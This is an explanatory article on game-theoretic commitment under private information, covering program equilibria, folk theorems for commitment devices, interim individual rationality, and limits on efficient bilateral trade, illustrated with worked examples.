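# Commitment under incomplete information: what contracts and programs can achieve when players do not know each other's payoffs

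## Conditional commitment and private information

Commitment under incomplete information is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It concerns people, firms, states or computer programs that each know something about their own situation that the others do not. They can bind themselves in advance, and can make their own conduct depend on how the others have bound themselves. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about how a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) trace the idea from Schelling through Nigel Howard's work of 1971 to models of the 2000s in which players submit computer programs or other devices to act for them. That line of work mostly assumed that players know what the others want. In *Commitment games with conditional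 information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) wrote that it had still neglected the losses that private information causes.

### Games, promises and commitments

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player from every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player values an outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. One version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

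| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other player's action. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a player who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a player who defects, so it is the best reply to either action. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. The only equilibrium here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

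A promise to cooperate does not help the row player, because it can still choose between payoffs of 3 and 4 when it acts, and the column player can work that out. A commitment removes that choice, whether through a contract that a court will enforce, an agent with irrevocable instructions, or a program that its owner cannot alter once it is running. But if the row player commits to cooperating whatever happens, the column player's best reply is to defect, which leaves the row player with 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided commitment produces mutual cooperation in this game. The row player needs a commitment that depends on what the column player has committed to.

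Shops make conditional commitments of this kind when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. A rival that cuts its price then wins no customers, because the matching shop's price falls too, so the clause can keep prices high. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, show that the effect of such a clause depends on timing. If firm A announces that it will charge a high price if firm B does and will otherwise sell at cost, and B moves second and believes the announcement, B can do no better than charge the high price. But if the firms move simultaneously and B simply posts the high price, A gains by undercutting it, so B needs a clause of its own. Two such clauses are consistent with both firms charging the high price and with both selling at cost, and they don't determine which happens. Other clauses are consistent with no outcome. Kalai, Kalai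 and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50 dollars. They can't both keep that promise, because each price would have to be 50 dollars below the other.

Tax treaties come closer to a workable form. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state, provided that their home state has a reciprocal agreement. Peters and Szentes observe that the neighbouring state cannot exempt Pennsylvanians unconditionally, because Pennsylvania would then have no reason to exempt anyone in return, so the neighbour needs a law like Pennsylvania's. Each law must therefore refer to the other law, not to the tax that the other state ends up charging, and a "reciprocal" law becomes one that exempts the residents of any state with a reciprocal law. This definition is circular,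 and much of the technical work in this field goes into preventing such circularity from causing problems.

Kalai and colleagues let each player choose a device, which binds the player to an action as a function of the other player's device. The two main kinds of device are contracts and programs. Their example is a divorce with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, and lawyers know which kind they face. With the payoffs above, a spouse who hires a flexible lawyer against a flexible lawyer gets 3. Switching to a tough lawyer makes the other lawyer aggressive and reduces the payoff to 1. A spouse who appears without a lawyer plays the default game (the game as it stands when nobody commits) and also gets at most 1.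 It is therefore an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, and they cooperate. Programs that read each other's source code can play the same role as the lawyers, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the resulting equilibrium program equilibrium.

### Types, beliefs and stages

The flexible lawyer's threat works because both spouses know what aggression costs. When payoffs are private, even describing the game is difficult. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery that draws a type for each player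 before play begins. Each player sees only its own type, which is everything it privately knows, including whatever determines its own payoffs. All players agree on the lottery's probabilities, which are called the common prior.

The models of commitment in Peters and Szentes and in DiGiovanni and Clifton assume a common prior. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, say that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and study players who must learn the type distribution by playing repeatedly.

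Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a small example. A seller owns an object worth either 0 or 80 dollars to him, and a potential buyer values it at either 20 or 100 dollars. Each knows only their own value, and the common prior gives each of the four pairings of types a probability of one quarter. Suppose both write down a value, and the object is sold at the price halfway between the two figures unless the seller's is higher, in which case there is no sale.

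| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Total gain from a sale | Price if both are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | none | no sale |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 90 |

The value of this arrangement to the seller depends on when he assesses it. At the ex post stage, when all types are known, a seller with value 0 who has met a buyer with value 100 makes a profit of 50. At the interim stage, the seller knows his own type but not the buyer's. If both sides are honest, a seller with value 0 then expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30, and a seller with value 80 expects 0.5 × (90 − 80) = 5. At the ex ante stage, he doesn't know even his own type, so he expects the average of 30 and 5, which is 17.5.

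However, a seller with value 0 gains by lying. Writing 80 instead loses the sale to the 20-dollar buyer but sells to the 100-dollar buyer at 90, for an expected 0.5 × 90 = 45, compared with 30 from honesty.

To predict what happens, we look for a Bayesian equilibrium. This is a strategy for each player, assigning an action to each of its types, such that every type does as well as it can given its beliefs about the others' types. In one such equilibrium, the seller always writes 80 and the buyer is honest. The seller with value 0 expects 45 and would expect only 30 by telling the truth. The seller with value 80 expects 5 and could only lose by writing 0. The buyer with value 100 pays 90 and keeps 10, but would lose the sale by claiming 20. The buyer with value 20 gets nothing, but would lose 70 by claiming 100. Myerson finds two other equilibria of the same rule, a mirror image that favours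 the buyer and one in which both sides sometimes lie.

In this example each side's type affects only its own payoff, but a type can also affect the other side's payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss two countries on the brink of war, one of which does not know whether the other's army is weak or strong. The army's strength is the second country's type, and it also determines the first country's chance of winning.

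### What a trusted outsider could achieve

An outcome is ex post efficient if, once all types are known, no alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The equilibrium just described is inefficient in this sense one time in four, when a seller with value 0 meets a buyer with value 20. They do not trade, though a price of 10 would have given each a profit of 10.

Perhaps a cleverer rule would do better. To find out, economists ask what a mechanism designer could achieve. The designer is a trusted outsider who collects reports from the players privately, cannot check them, and then tells the players what to do. By a result called the revelation principle, no other institution that relies on unverified statements can do better. For any equilibrium of such an institution, even one in which players lie, the designer can ask for honest reports, work out what each type would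 have said in the original institution, and carry out whatever would have followed. If a player could gain by lying to the designer, it could also have gained by behaving differently in the original institution, so its behaviour there would not have been an equilibrium. Economists therefore need to search only among plans that make honesty an equilibrium, which they call incentive compatible.

For the buyer and seller, Myerson works out the plan that loses the fewest worthwhile sales. If the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 100, they trade at 50. If the values are 0 and 20, they trade with probability 5/6 at a price of 20, and if they are 80 and 100, with probability 5/6 at a price of 80. A seller with value 0 expects 33.33 whether he is honest or claims 80, because the one-in-six chance of no deal removes any gain from lying. Sales that would benefit both sides fail with probability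 1/12, and no incentive-compatible plan that both would accept can lower that figure. Before learning their values, the two traders together expect 35 if every worthwhile sale takes place, 33.33 under this plan, and 30 in the equilibrium where the seller always writes 80.

The plan works only because the reports are confidential. If a seller with value 0 learned before reporting that the buyer had reported 100, he would report 80 and expect 5/6 × 80, about 67, instead of 50. Players who read each other's contracts have no confidential channel unless they can build one.

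Who owns the object at the start also matters. If the owner were the person who values it at 20 or 100, a fixed price of 50 that either side could refuse would lead to every worthwhile sale. The waste therefore depends on both private information and what each player gets if they don't trade.

Efficiency has other meanings besides the ex post one. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six, which differ in the stage at which welfare is measured and in whether they allow for the players' incentives. The stage can change which plan a player prefers. Under the plan with probability 5/6, each trader expects a gain of 16.67 ex ante, but a seller who knows that his value is 80 expects no gain. He would prefer another of Myerson's plans, in which he sells to the 100-dollar buyer half the time at a price of 100, for an expected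 gain of 5, although that plan is worth only 15 ex ante. Players who commit at the interim stage will judge plans as he does. Ex post efficiency remains the natural standard of success, since it requires that nothing of value go to waste, and a mechanism designer may be unable to meet it.

### Ignorance of payoffs, actions and programs

Private information about payoffs is easy to confuse with two other gaps in what players know. Harsanyi separated incomplete information, which is ignorance of the rules of the game or of the payoffs, from imperfect information, which is ignorance of the moves that players have made. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players know every payoff, and neither sees the other's action before choosing. The remedies differ as well. Investors who cannot see whether a manager works hard have to give the manager a stake in the result, as Myerson shows, while investors who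 cannot tell whether the manager is competent have to make it worthwhile to answer honestly. (Harsanyi's lottery turns ignorance of payoffs into ignorance of a move by chance, which is why the usual tools of game theory apply to it. The players still do not know each other's payoffs.)

The remaining gap is that players may not know the other side's program or contract. Flexible lawyers can cooperate selectively only because they recognise one another. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes this as a practical weakness of conditional commitment, which requires players to reveal their strategies or source code. Most of the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that devices can read each other. Even then, reading a program may not reveal its owner's payoffs, since two sellers with different costs can submit the same code. The code does reveal the owner's type if each type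 submits different code.

The question is which outcomes players can support with binding, mutually dependent commitments when they know their own types but not each other's. They can sign contracts or submit programs that react to one another, but they have no trusted outsider to report to. If payoffs were known, a device would only need to recognise and punish departures from the agreed conduct. With private payoffs, the players may also want their actions to depend on facts that only one of them knows, and they may have to punish someone without knowing what would hurt that player. Forges (2013) gave one answer in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, and other authors have given others under different assumptions about what devices can do and reveal.

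## Why the standard theorems assume known payoffs

When all players know everyone's payoffs, conditional commitments can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to. In the proof, the players name a target outcome and submit contracts or programs that check for one another and punish anyone who submits something else. Most of these steps rely on known payoffs, and they fail in different ways when payoffs are private.

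### Programs that compare texts

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds on John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file, so another program can read it and compare it with its own text. In Tennenholtz's model, each player submits a program, which a computer runs to produce an action for that player or a probability for each action. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and this is an equilibrium for the same reason as with two flexible lawyers. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea of such a program to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard, who is not the Nigel Howard of the 1971 work.

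Because the program compares texts, a rival program with the same behaviour but one extra line counts as a deviation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, and study programs that run one another instead. Comparing texts does have the advantage of always finishing.

Few games have an action as obviously suited to punishment as defection, so Tennenholtz needs a general measure of how hard the others can punish a player. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it makes its best reply to what they do. With two players, player 1's minmax payoff is

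v₁ = min over σ₂ of [max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, σ₂)],

where a₁ is an action of player 1, σ₂ is a strategy of player 2 that may choose among actions at random, and u₁ is player 1's payoff. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two players can fight over a prize or relinquish it:

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the column player fights, the row player's best reply is to fight too, which gives a payoff of 2. If the column player relinquishes, the row player can fight and get 10. The column player therefore punishes hardest by fighting, so the row player's minmax payoff is 2. The same holds with the roles reversed.

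Tennenholtz's general program works for any number of players. It contains each player's part in the agreed conduct and, for each possible deviator, each other player's part in the punishment. The program compares every other program with its own text. If all of them match, it plays its owner's part in the agreed conduct. If only player 3's program differs, it plays its owner's part in holding player 3 to the minmax payoff. Nobody gains by submitting a different program if the agreed conduct gives every player at least its minmax payoff. Payoffs that meet this condition are called individually rational. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce every individually rational set of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomizing.

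Game theorists call results of this form folk theorems, after a similar result for games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Players in a repeated game punish a deviation in later rounds, but a program can punish it in the same round because it reads the deviator's program before anyone acts.

### Avoiding circles and sharing a lottery

Kalai and colleagues proved a more general version, the commitment folk theorem, for commitment devices of any kind. They first had to deal with conditional commitments that fit several outcomes or none. For example, if two sellers each promise to match the other's price, any shared price fits both promises, but if each promises to undercut the other, no pair of prices does.

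Bastianello and Ismail allow such conditions and give all players the worst payoff in the game whenever the players' conditions do not determine an outcome. As a result, with four or more players, every outcome is an equilibrium, however bad it is for some player, because the players can arrange their conditions so that if any one of them deviates, everyone gets the worst payoff.

In the model of Kalai and colleagues, each player's commitment device responds only to the other player's device, never to the action that device selects. The model consists of a list of devices for each player and a table that gives exactly one pair of actions for every pair of devices, so no commitment can be ambiguous or contradictory.

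They also wanted players to be able to coordinate their random choices. In the fighting game, a fair coin could decide who fights and who relinquishes, giving each player an expected payoff of 5. If the players instead randomise separately and each fights with probability p, each expects 10p − 8p², which is at most 3⅛, when p is 5/8. They fall short of 5 because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only outcomes of separate randomisation.

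The players can replace the coin without outside help. Each secretly submits the number 1 or 2 along with a contract. If the numbers match, the row player fights and the column player relinquishes; otherwise, the players swap roles. A player who picks each number with probability one half makes the odds even, whatever the other player picks. To produce other odds, each player submits a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select a pair of actions.

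In the general proof, a device has three parts: a target lottery over pairs of actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action drawn in advance from the strategy that holds the other player to its minmax payoff. If both players name the same target, their numbers together determine their actions. Otherwise, each plays its fall-back action. A player gains nothing by changing its number, because the other player's number is random, and if it changes its target, the other player punishes it with the fall-back action.

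The fall-back action has to stay hidden from the other player's device. In a variant of the fighting game with two fighting styles, one player does better when the styles differ and the other does better when they match. A punisher who picks a style at random holds the deviator to a payoff of 2, but a deviator whose device could read the chosen style would get 3. Kalai and colleagues therefore exclude from their model any device that reacts to the other player's fall-back action.

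Their theorem states that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single collection of devices supports every lottery over outcomes that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs. Players may also decline to commit and choose an action that the other side's device cannot observe. This option ensures that no equilibrium gives a player less than the minmax payoff, because a player who declines faces some fixed behaviour from the opponent, and a best reply to any fixed behaviour is worth at least that much. Peters and Szentes point out that Tennenholtz's theorem does not rule out such equilibria. The construction extends to more than two players if the punishers coordinate their random choices in the same way, which can hold a deviator to a lower payoff than separate randomisation would.

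### Where the proof uses the payoffs

Before they submit anything, the players need to know what payoffs each outcome brings and what each of them would accept, because otherwise they cannot choose a target. They must also settle on the same target, and there are usually many candidates. Kalai and colleagues expect that players would do this by talking beforehand, as the parties to a contract do. When payoffs are private, players can use that conversation to mislead each other.

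The punishment depends on the payoffs as well. In Tennenholtz's program the punishments are constants, which the programmer has to work out from the deviator's payoffs. The programmer must also check that every player gets at least as much from the target as from being punished. Only the recognition step uses no payoffs, since a program can compare two texts without any information about what their owners want.

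The last check can fail if the fighting game changes slightly. Suppose the row player may be weak, with the payoffs in the table, or tough, in which case a fight is worth 6 to it instead of 2. Only the row player knows its type. The fair lottery is worth 5 to either type. A weak row player accepts the lottery because its minmax payoff is 2, but a tough one would rather submit some other device and be punished with a fight, which gives it 6. The column player then gets 2 instead of 5.

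If the column player knew the row player's type, it could offer a weak player the fair lottery and a tough player a 60 percent chance of winning the prize. But if it doesn't know the type, a weak row player would claim to be tough and expect 6 rather than 5. The column player's device cannot detect this lie, because a weak player can submit exactly the same text as a tough one. Both types value the prize at 10, so any agreement that always avoids fighting has to give them the same chance of winning it.

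The column player can offer every type of row player the 60 percent lottery, for an expected payoff of 4, or offer every type the fair lottery and fight the tough types. The second policy has an expected payoff of 5 − 3π, where π is the probability that the row player is tough, so it is better only if π is below one third. The theorems for known payoffs do not depend on any such probability.

### Devices as messages

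A player who chooses a different device for each of its types also reveals information to the others. Kalai and colleagues show that this can help, using an example in which a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and knows whether the treasure is there, and Player 2 lives at the second place and knows whether it is there. They can't talk, and they move simultaneously.

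Without devices, the players do best if each stays at home when the treasure is there and otherwise goes to the other player's home. They then find the treasure two times in three. With devices, each player can choose between a stubborn one and a flexible one. The stubborn device always stays at home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at their home and the flexible one otherwise. They now find the treasure every time, because the flexible device reacts to the other player's choice, which reveals whether the treasure is at that player's home.

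Both players in this example want the information to be shared. When interests conflict, revealing information in the same way can hurt the player who reveals it. Peters and Szentes note that a player planning to deviate can condition its actions on the others' contracts, and so on whatever those contracts reveal about the others' types. Players may then prefer contracts that reveal less, even if this means the agreed actions cannot depend on some useful information. This problem does not arise when payoffs are known, because players have no private information about them to reveal.

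### Punishing a player of unknown type

In the fighting game, the column player at least knows how to punish, because fighting is the harshest response to both types. This is not always so. Suppose that one player, the punisher, can choose L or R if the other player, its partner, refuses a deal. The partner is of type A or type B, and its payoff after a refusal depends on its type:

| Partner's type | Punisher chooses L | Punisher chooses R |
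|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4 |
| **B** | 4 | 0 |

A punisher who knows the partner's type can hold the partner to a payoff of 0 by choosing L against type A and R against type B. The minmax payoff of each known type is therefore 0, so a deal that gives either type a payoff of 1 would pass the test in the standard theorems.

A punisher who doesn't know the type has to choose one punishment for both. If it plays L with probability q, type A expects 4(1 − q) and type B expects 4q. These add up to 4 whatever q is. A deal that pays x_A to type A and x_B to type B therefore keeps both from refusing only if

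x_A + x_B ≥ 4.

The deal that pays 1 to each type fails because the punisher must play L at least three quarters of the time to hold type A to 1, and type B can then get at least 3 by refusing. Asking the partner for its type after a refusal would not help, because each type would claim to be the other. If type B is rare, the punisher might play L and accept that type B will refuse, but then the deal no longer covers both types.

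Deals that pay 3 to type A and 1 to type B pass the test, as do deals that pay 1 to type A and 3 to type B. A payoff of 1 is thus enough for type A in some deals and too little in others, depending on what type B gets, so no single number can serve as type A's minmax payoff. The condition that replaces it, interim individual rationality, requires that there be one punishment, chosen without knowing the player's type, that gives no type more than the deal does. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, point out that this condition cannot be split into a separate minimum for each type.

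They also give a complete game with this structure. An informed player chooses top or bottom while an uninformed player chooses left or right. One type of the informed player gets 1 from top-left and nothing elsewhere, and the other type gets 1 from bottom-right and nothing elsewhere. The uninformed player gets 2 from top-right and nothing elsewhere. Consider a lottery that selects top-right half the time and top-left and bottom-right a quarter of the time each. It pays 1/4 to either type and 1 to the uninformed player. The lottery treats both types alike, so neither can gain by lying. But any single punishment leaves the two types with payoffs that add up to 1, and the lottery pays them only 1/2 between them. (The same payoffs can be an equilibrium if the players repeat the game without end.)

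### Games with a uniform punishment

Forges and Salomon identify a class of games in which the difficulty disappears. A uniform punishment is one strategy that holds every type of an opponent down as far as if the punisher knew the type. In the notation used above, it is a strategy σ₂ of player 2 such that

u₁(t, a₁, σ₂) ≤ v₁(t) for every type t and every action a₁ of player 1,

where v₁(t) is the minmax payoff that type t would have if player 2 knew its type. The L/R example has no such strategy. Fighting is a uniform punishment in the fighting game, because it holds a weak player to 2 and a tough player to 6.

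Another example is a university department that needs one of two colleagues to attend a committee meeting. Representation is worth 1 to both. Each privately knows the value of the time that attending would take. If one colleague refuses, the other can attend and get 1, or stay away and keep the value of the time. A colleague whose time is worth 0.5 therefore gets at most 1, and one whose time is worth 3 gets at most 3. Neither figure would be lower if the colleague who refuses knew the other's type. Forges and Salomon write that uniform punishments also exist in several economic applications, including auctions and competition among a few firms.

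If a uniform punishment exists and each player's type affects only its own payoffs, the punisher doesn't need to know which type it is punishing. Interim individual rationality then again sets a separate minimum for each type, equal to the minmax payoff it would have if its type were known. But players can still gain by lying about their types. Suppose the colleagues agree that whoever has less valuable time will attend. A colleague whose time is worth 0.5 gets 1 by attending, but gets 1.5 by pretending to be busy if the other then attends instead.

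### When known payoffs are a reasonable assumption

Players might fail to cooperate because they cannot bind themselves or because they do not know enough about each other. The standard theorems assume known payoffs, which removes the second problem and allowed Tennenholtz, and Kalai and colleagues, to show that conditional commitment is enough to solve the first. Had they started with private payoffs, a failure to cooperate could have come from either problem.

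Assuming known payoffs lets the standard theorems avoid assumptions about players' beliefs. The players can check a proposed agreement against the payoff table without a common prior. The assumption is nearly true for players who care only about the stated prizes they compete for, or for firms whose costs are on public record.

Recent work on programs still often assumes that players know each other's payoffs. *Parametric Open-Source Games* (2026) lets players choose numerical parameters that determine their behaviour, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in games where programs read each other. Both take the payoffs as given. In the later version of *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their paper as the first study of program equilibrium under private information.

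Some agreements need much less than full knowledge of the payoffs. Tennenholtz's proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes. Suppose the players keep the exact values private, but everyone knows that every type ranks the outcomes in the usual way. Defection is then a uniform punishment, and every type prefers mutual cooperation to facing it. Since the agreed conduct is the same for all types, no player gains by lying about its type, and the program that compares texts works unchanged.

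## Commitment limited only by truthful reporting

Programs that compare texts are enough when every type wants the same conduct. But many agreements are worthwhile only if actions depend on the players' types, which the players then have to report. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* has the most favourable result for this case. Players who make conditional commitments at the interim stage can support exactly the payoffs that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational. A mechanism designer who could enforce punishments would face the same three conditions, so the players lose nothing by doing without one. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* reaches a similar result for a narrower class of games, in which types are independent, each type affects only its owner's payoffs, and uniform punishments exist.

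### Three conditions on payoffs

Let t be the list of all players' types, and t₋ᵢ the types of everyone except player i. An allocation μ assigns to each t a lottery μ(t) over combinations of actions. E[ · | tᵢ] is an average over the other players' types, using the probabilities that the common prior gives them once player i knows its own type tᵢ. A set of payoffs, one for each type of each player, is feasible if some allocation μ produces it:

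xᵢ(tᵢ) = E[uᵢ(t, μ(t)) | tᵢ] for every player i and type tᵢ.

The allocation is incentive compatible if no type gains by being treated as another type sᵢ:

xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ E[uᵢ(t, μ(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ] for every player i and all types tᵢ and sᵢ.

On the right-hand side, the false report sᵢ changes the actions, but the true type still determines the player's payoff from them.

The payoffs are interim individually rational if, for each player i, there is a punishment τ₋ᵢ by the other players such that

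xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ max over aᵢ of E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ, τ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ] for every type tᵢ.

The same punishment has to work for every type. In the example with punishments L and R, each type has some punishment that deters it from refusing a payoff of 1, but no single punishment deters both types.

The punishment may depend on the punishers' own types, t₋ᵢ. Forges and Salomon point out that this makes no difference when types are independent and affect only their owners' payoffs. A deviator then cares only about the average punishment, and the punishers can use that average whatever their types are. The condition then does not depend on the common prior.

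The example of the two colleagues who need to send someone to a committee meeting shows how the conditions work together. Suppose each colleague is free with probability p and busy otherwise, independently of the other. A free colleague's time is worth 0.5, and a busy colleague's time is worth 3. A colleague who attends gets a payoff of 1, and one who stays away gets the value of their time, plus 1 if the other attends. They consider a plan in which the free colleague attends if only one is free, a coin toss decides who attends if both are free, and nobody attends if both are busy.

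A free colleague expects 1.25 against another free colleague and 1 against a busy one, or 1 + p/4 on average. A free colleague who pretends to be busy gets 1.5 if the other is free, but only 0.5 if the other is busy, because then nobody attends. That is 0.5 + p on average, so honesty is best if p is at most 2/3. A busy colleague expects 3 + p and has no reason to lie. The punishment is to stay away, which holds a free colleague to 1 and a busy one to 3. Both types expect more than this from the plan, so the colleagues can support it if p is at most 2/3.

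If p is higher, they can make claiming to be busy less attractive. Suppose a busy colleague paired with a free one attends one time in three. The plan then works for p up to 8/9, and a busy colleague expects exactly 3, the same as after refusing.

### How devices carry out an agreement

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's account of the theorem, each player chooses a device based on its own type. The device takes the other players' devices and a random signal as inputs and selects an action. Players cannot prove their types to one another, so their types can affect the agreed actions only through what they choose to submit.

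For two players, the device of Kalai and colleagues can do this with one extra part, a report of the player's own type. Each player submits this report along with a target (now an allocation μ), a number and a fall-back action. If both players name the same allocation, the devices look up the lottery it assigns to the two reported types and use the two numbers to select a pair of actions from it. Otherwise, each device plays its fall-back action. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) builds contracts from similar parts, with a type report and a set of correlating numbers from each player, but its contracts do not enforce punishments.

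A player can depart from this arrangement in three ways. It can change its number, which again has no effect on the odds. It can report a false type, which gains it nothing if the allocation is incentive compatible. Or it can name a different allocation and choose its own action. In that case, the other player plays a fall-back action that it had already drawn without knowing the deviator's type, so every type of deviator faces the same punishment. Interim individual rationality ensures that no type gains from this third deviation.

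The conditions are also necessary. Any type can submit the device that another type would have submitted, and the other players' devices will react to it the same way. If a type could gain by being treated as another, the original choices would not have been an equilibrium. A player can also decline to commit and choose its action privately. The others' devices can respond to the refusal but not to the refuser's type or action, so every type faces the same punishment. A player would refuse if its best reply to that punishment gave it a higher expected payoff than committing.

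With three or more players, the punishers may want to pool what they know about their own types. Forges and Serrano (2011), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, explain that the players report their types once, for use in the agreement. The agreement has to be incentive compatible, but the punishments do not, because a player deciding what to report expects everyone else to keep to the agreement and so does not expect its report to be used to punish anyone.

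As when payoffs are known, the players can use the same collection of devices for every agreement. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* shows that all these payoffs are equilibrium payoffs of one "universal, deterministic commitment game". With two players, the game with four-part devices is universal because the players name the allocation themselves, and deterministic because each pair of devices leads to a single pair of actions. All the randomness comes from the players' choices of numbers and fall-back actions.

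These devices also keep reports confidential, as a mechanism designer otherwise would. Each device in the collection can respond to the other player's report only by carrying out the agreed allocation. If a deviator's device could choose an action after reading the report, the deviator might do better than the condition on punishments allows.

It also matters that the players commit before they learn each other's types. Suppose instead that the two colleagues can still withdraw from the plan after announcing their types. A free colleague who pretends to be busy gets 1.5 if the other is free. If the other is busy, the liar can withdraw and attend, for a payoff of 1. Lying is worth 1 + p/2 on average, more than the 1 + p/4 from honesty, so the original plan fails for every positive p. Forges and Salomon show that players in an infinitely repeated game can withdraw in this way, and that some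 such games have no equilibrium. Players who commit at the interim stage can always reach some agreement, because the payoffs they can support include those from every Bayesian equilibrium of the default game.

### What truthful reporting costs

In the committee example, the colleagues lose little from the need to make truthful reporting worthwhile. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite 1983) shows that this need can make efficiency impossible. A seller has a private cost c of giving up an object, and a buyer has a private value v for it. The cost and the value are independent, and each can fall anywhere in an interval. If the two intervals overlap, no incentive-compatible plan that every type would accept can guarantee a sale whenever v exceeds c without a subsidy from an outsider.

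The reason is easiest to see when c and v are both uniform between 0 and 1. A seller can always report a cost slightly higher than the true one, say by an amount h. The seller would then be treated like a seller with that higher cost, but would gain an extra h whenever there was a sale. To keep the seller honest, the plan must therefore pay each seller more than a seller whose cost is higher by h, and the difference must be about h times the probability of a sale. Added up over all higher costs, these differences give the least that a seller with cost c must expect:

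U(c) ≥ ∫ from c to 1 of P(s) ds,

where P(s) is the probability that a seller with cost s makes a sale. If every worthwhile sale takes place, P(s) = 1 − s and the integral is (1 − c)²/2. The average over all costs is 1/6. The same argument for the buyer gives another 1/6, so the traders together must expect at least 1/3. But the average gain from trade is only 1/6, which leaves a shortfall of 1/6.

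The traders can close this gap by giving up some sales. Suppose they trade only if v exceeds c by at least k. The average gain is then (1 − k)²(1 + 2k)/6, and the minimum they must expect to receive is (1 − k)³/3. The gain covers this minimum if k is at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that k = 1/4 is best among all plans that satisfy the conditions, including plans of other forms.

| Rule for trading | Share of worthwhile sales made | Average total gain | Least the traders must expect |
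|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever v exceeds c | all | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/16 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| At a fixed price of 1/2, if both accept | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Under the best plan, only 56 percent of the worthwhile sales take place, but they produce about 84 percent of the possible gains, because the lost sales are those with the smallest gains.

The rule in Myerson's example, which sets the price halfway between the prices the two traders name, already achieves this. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this rule, in which the seller names 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer names 2v/3 + 1/12. The buyer's price is higher when v exceeds c by more than 1/4. More elaborate contracts cannot increase the total gain, because the limit applies to every equilibrium of every set of bargaining rules that lets either side refuse at no loss,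 including rules under which the traders write contracts that react to one another.

Even a severe penalty for lying would have no effect, because a seller with a cost of 0.2 can submit the same contract as a seller with a cost of 0.6. If costs could be verified after the sale, the contract could penalize a false report. Forges and Serrano note that the incentive constraints then disappear, as they also do if players can prove their types when they commit.

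The loss does depend on when the traders commit and on what they can threaten. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's plans, which are efficient and incentive compatible and need no subsidy, but leave some types expecting to lose. Two traders who signed such a plan before learning their values could each expect a gain of 1/12. A seller who already knew that her cost was close to 1 would refuse it, unless refusing brought a large enough penalty. If each trader could impose a loss of 1/12 on the other for refusing, every worthwhile sale could take place, because even the types with the least to gain would lose no more by accepting than by refusing. The theorem assumes no such penalty, so a trader who refuses keeps the object or the money.

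It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the traders however much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, assume instead that people want the object more when they are richer. Efficient trade then becomes possible if private information does not affect the traders' preferences too strongly. Economists still use the 1983 model as their baseline. For example, Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend it to two parties negotiating over two assets.

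### Beliefs, signals and exact partners

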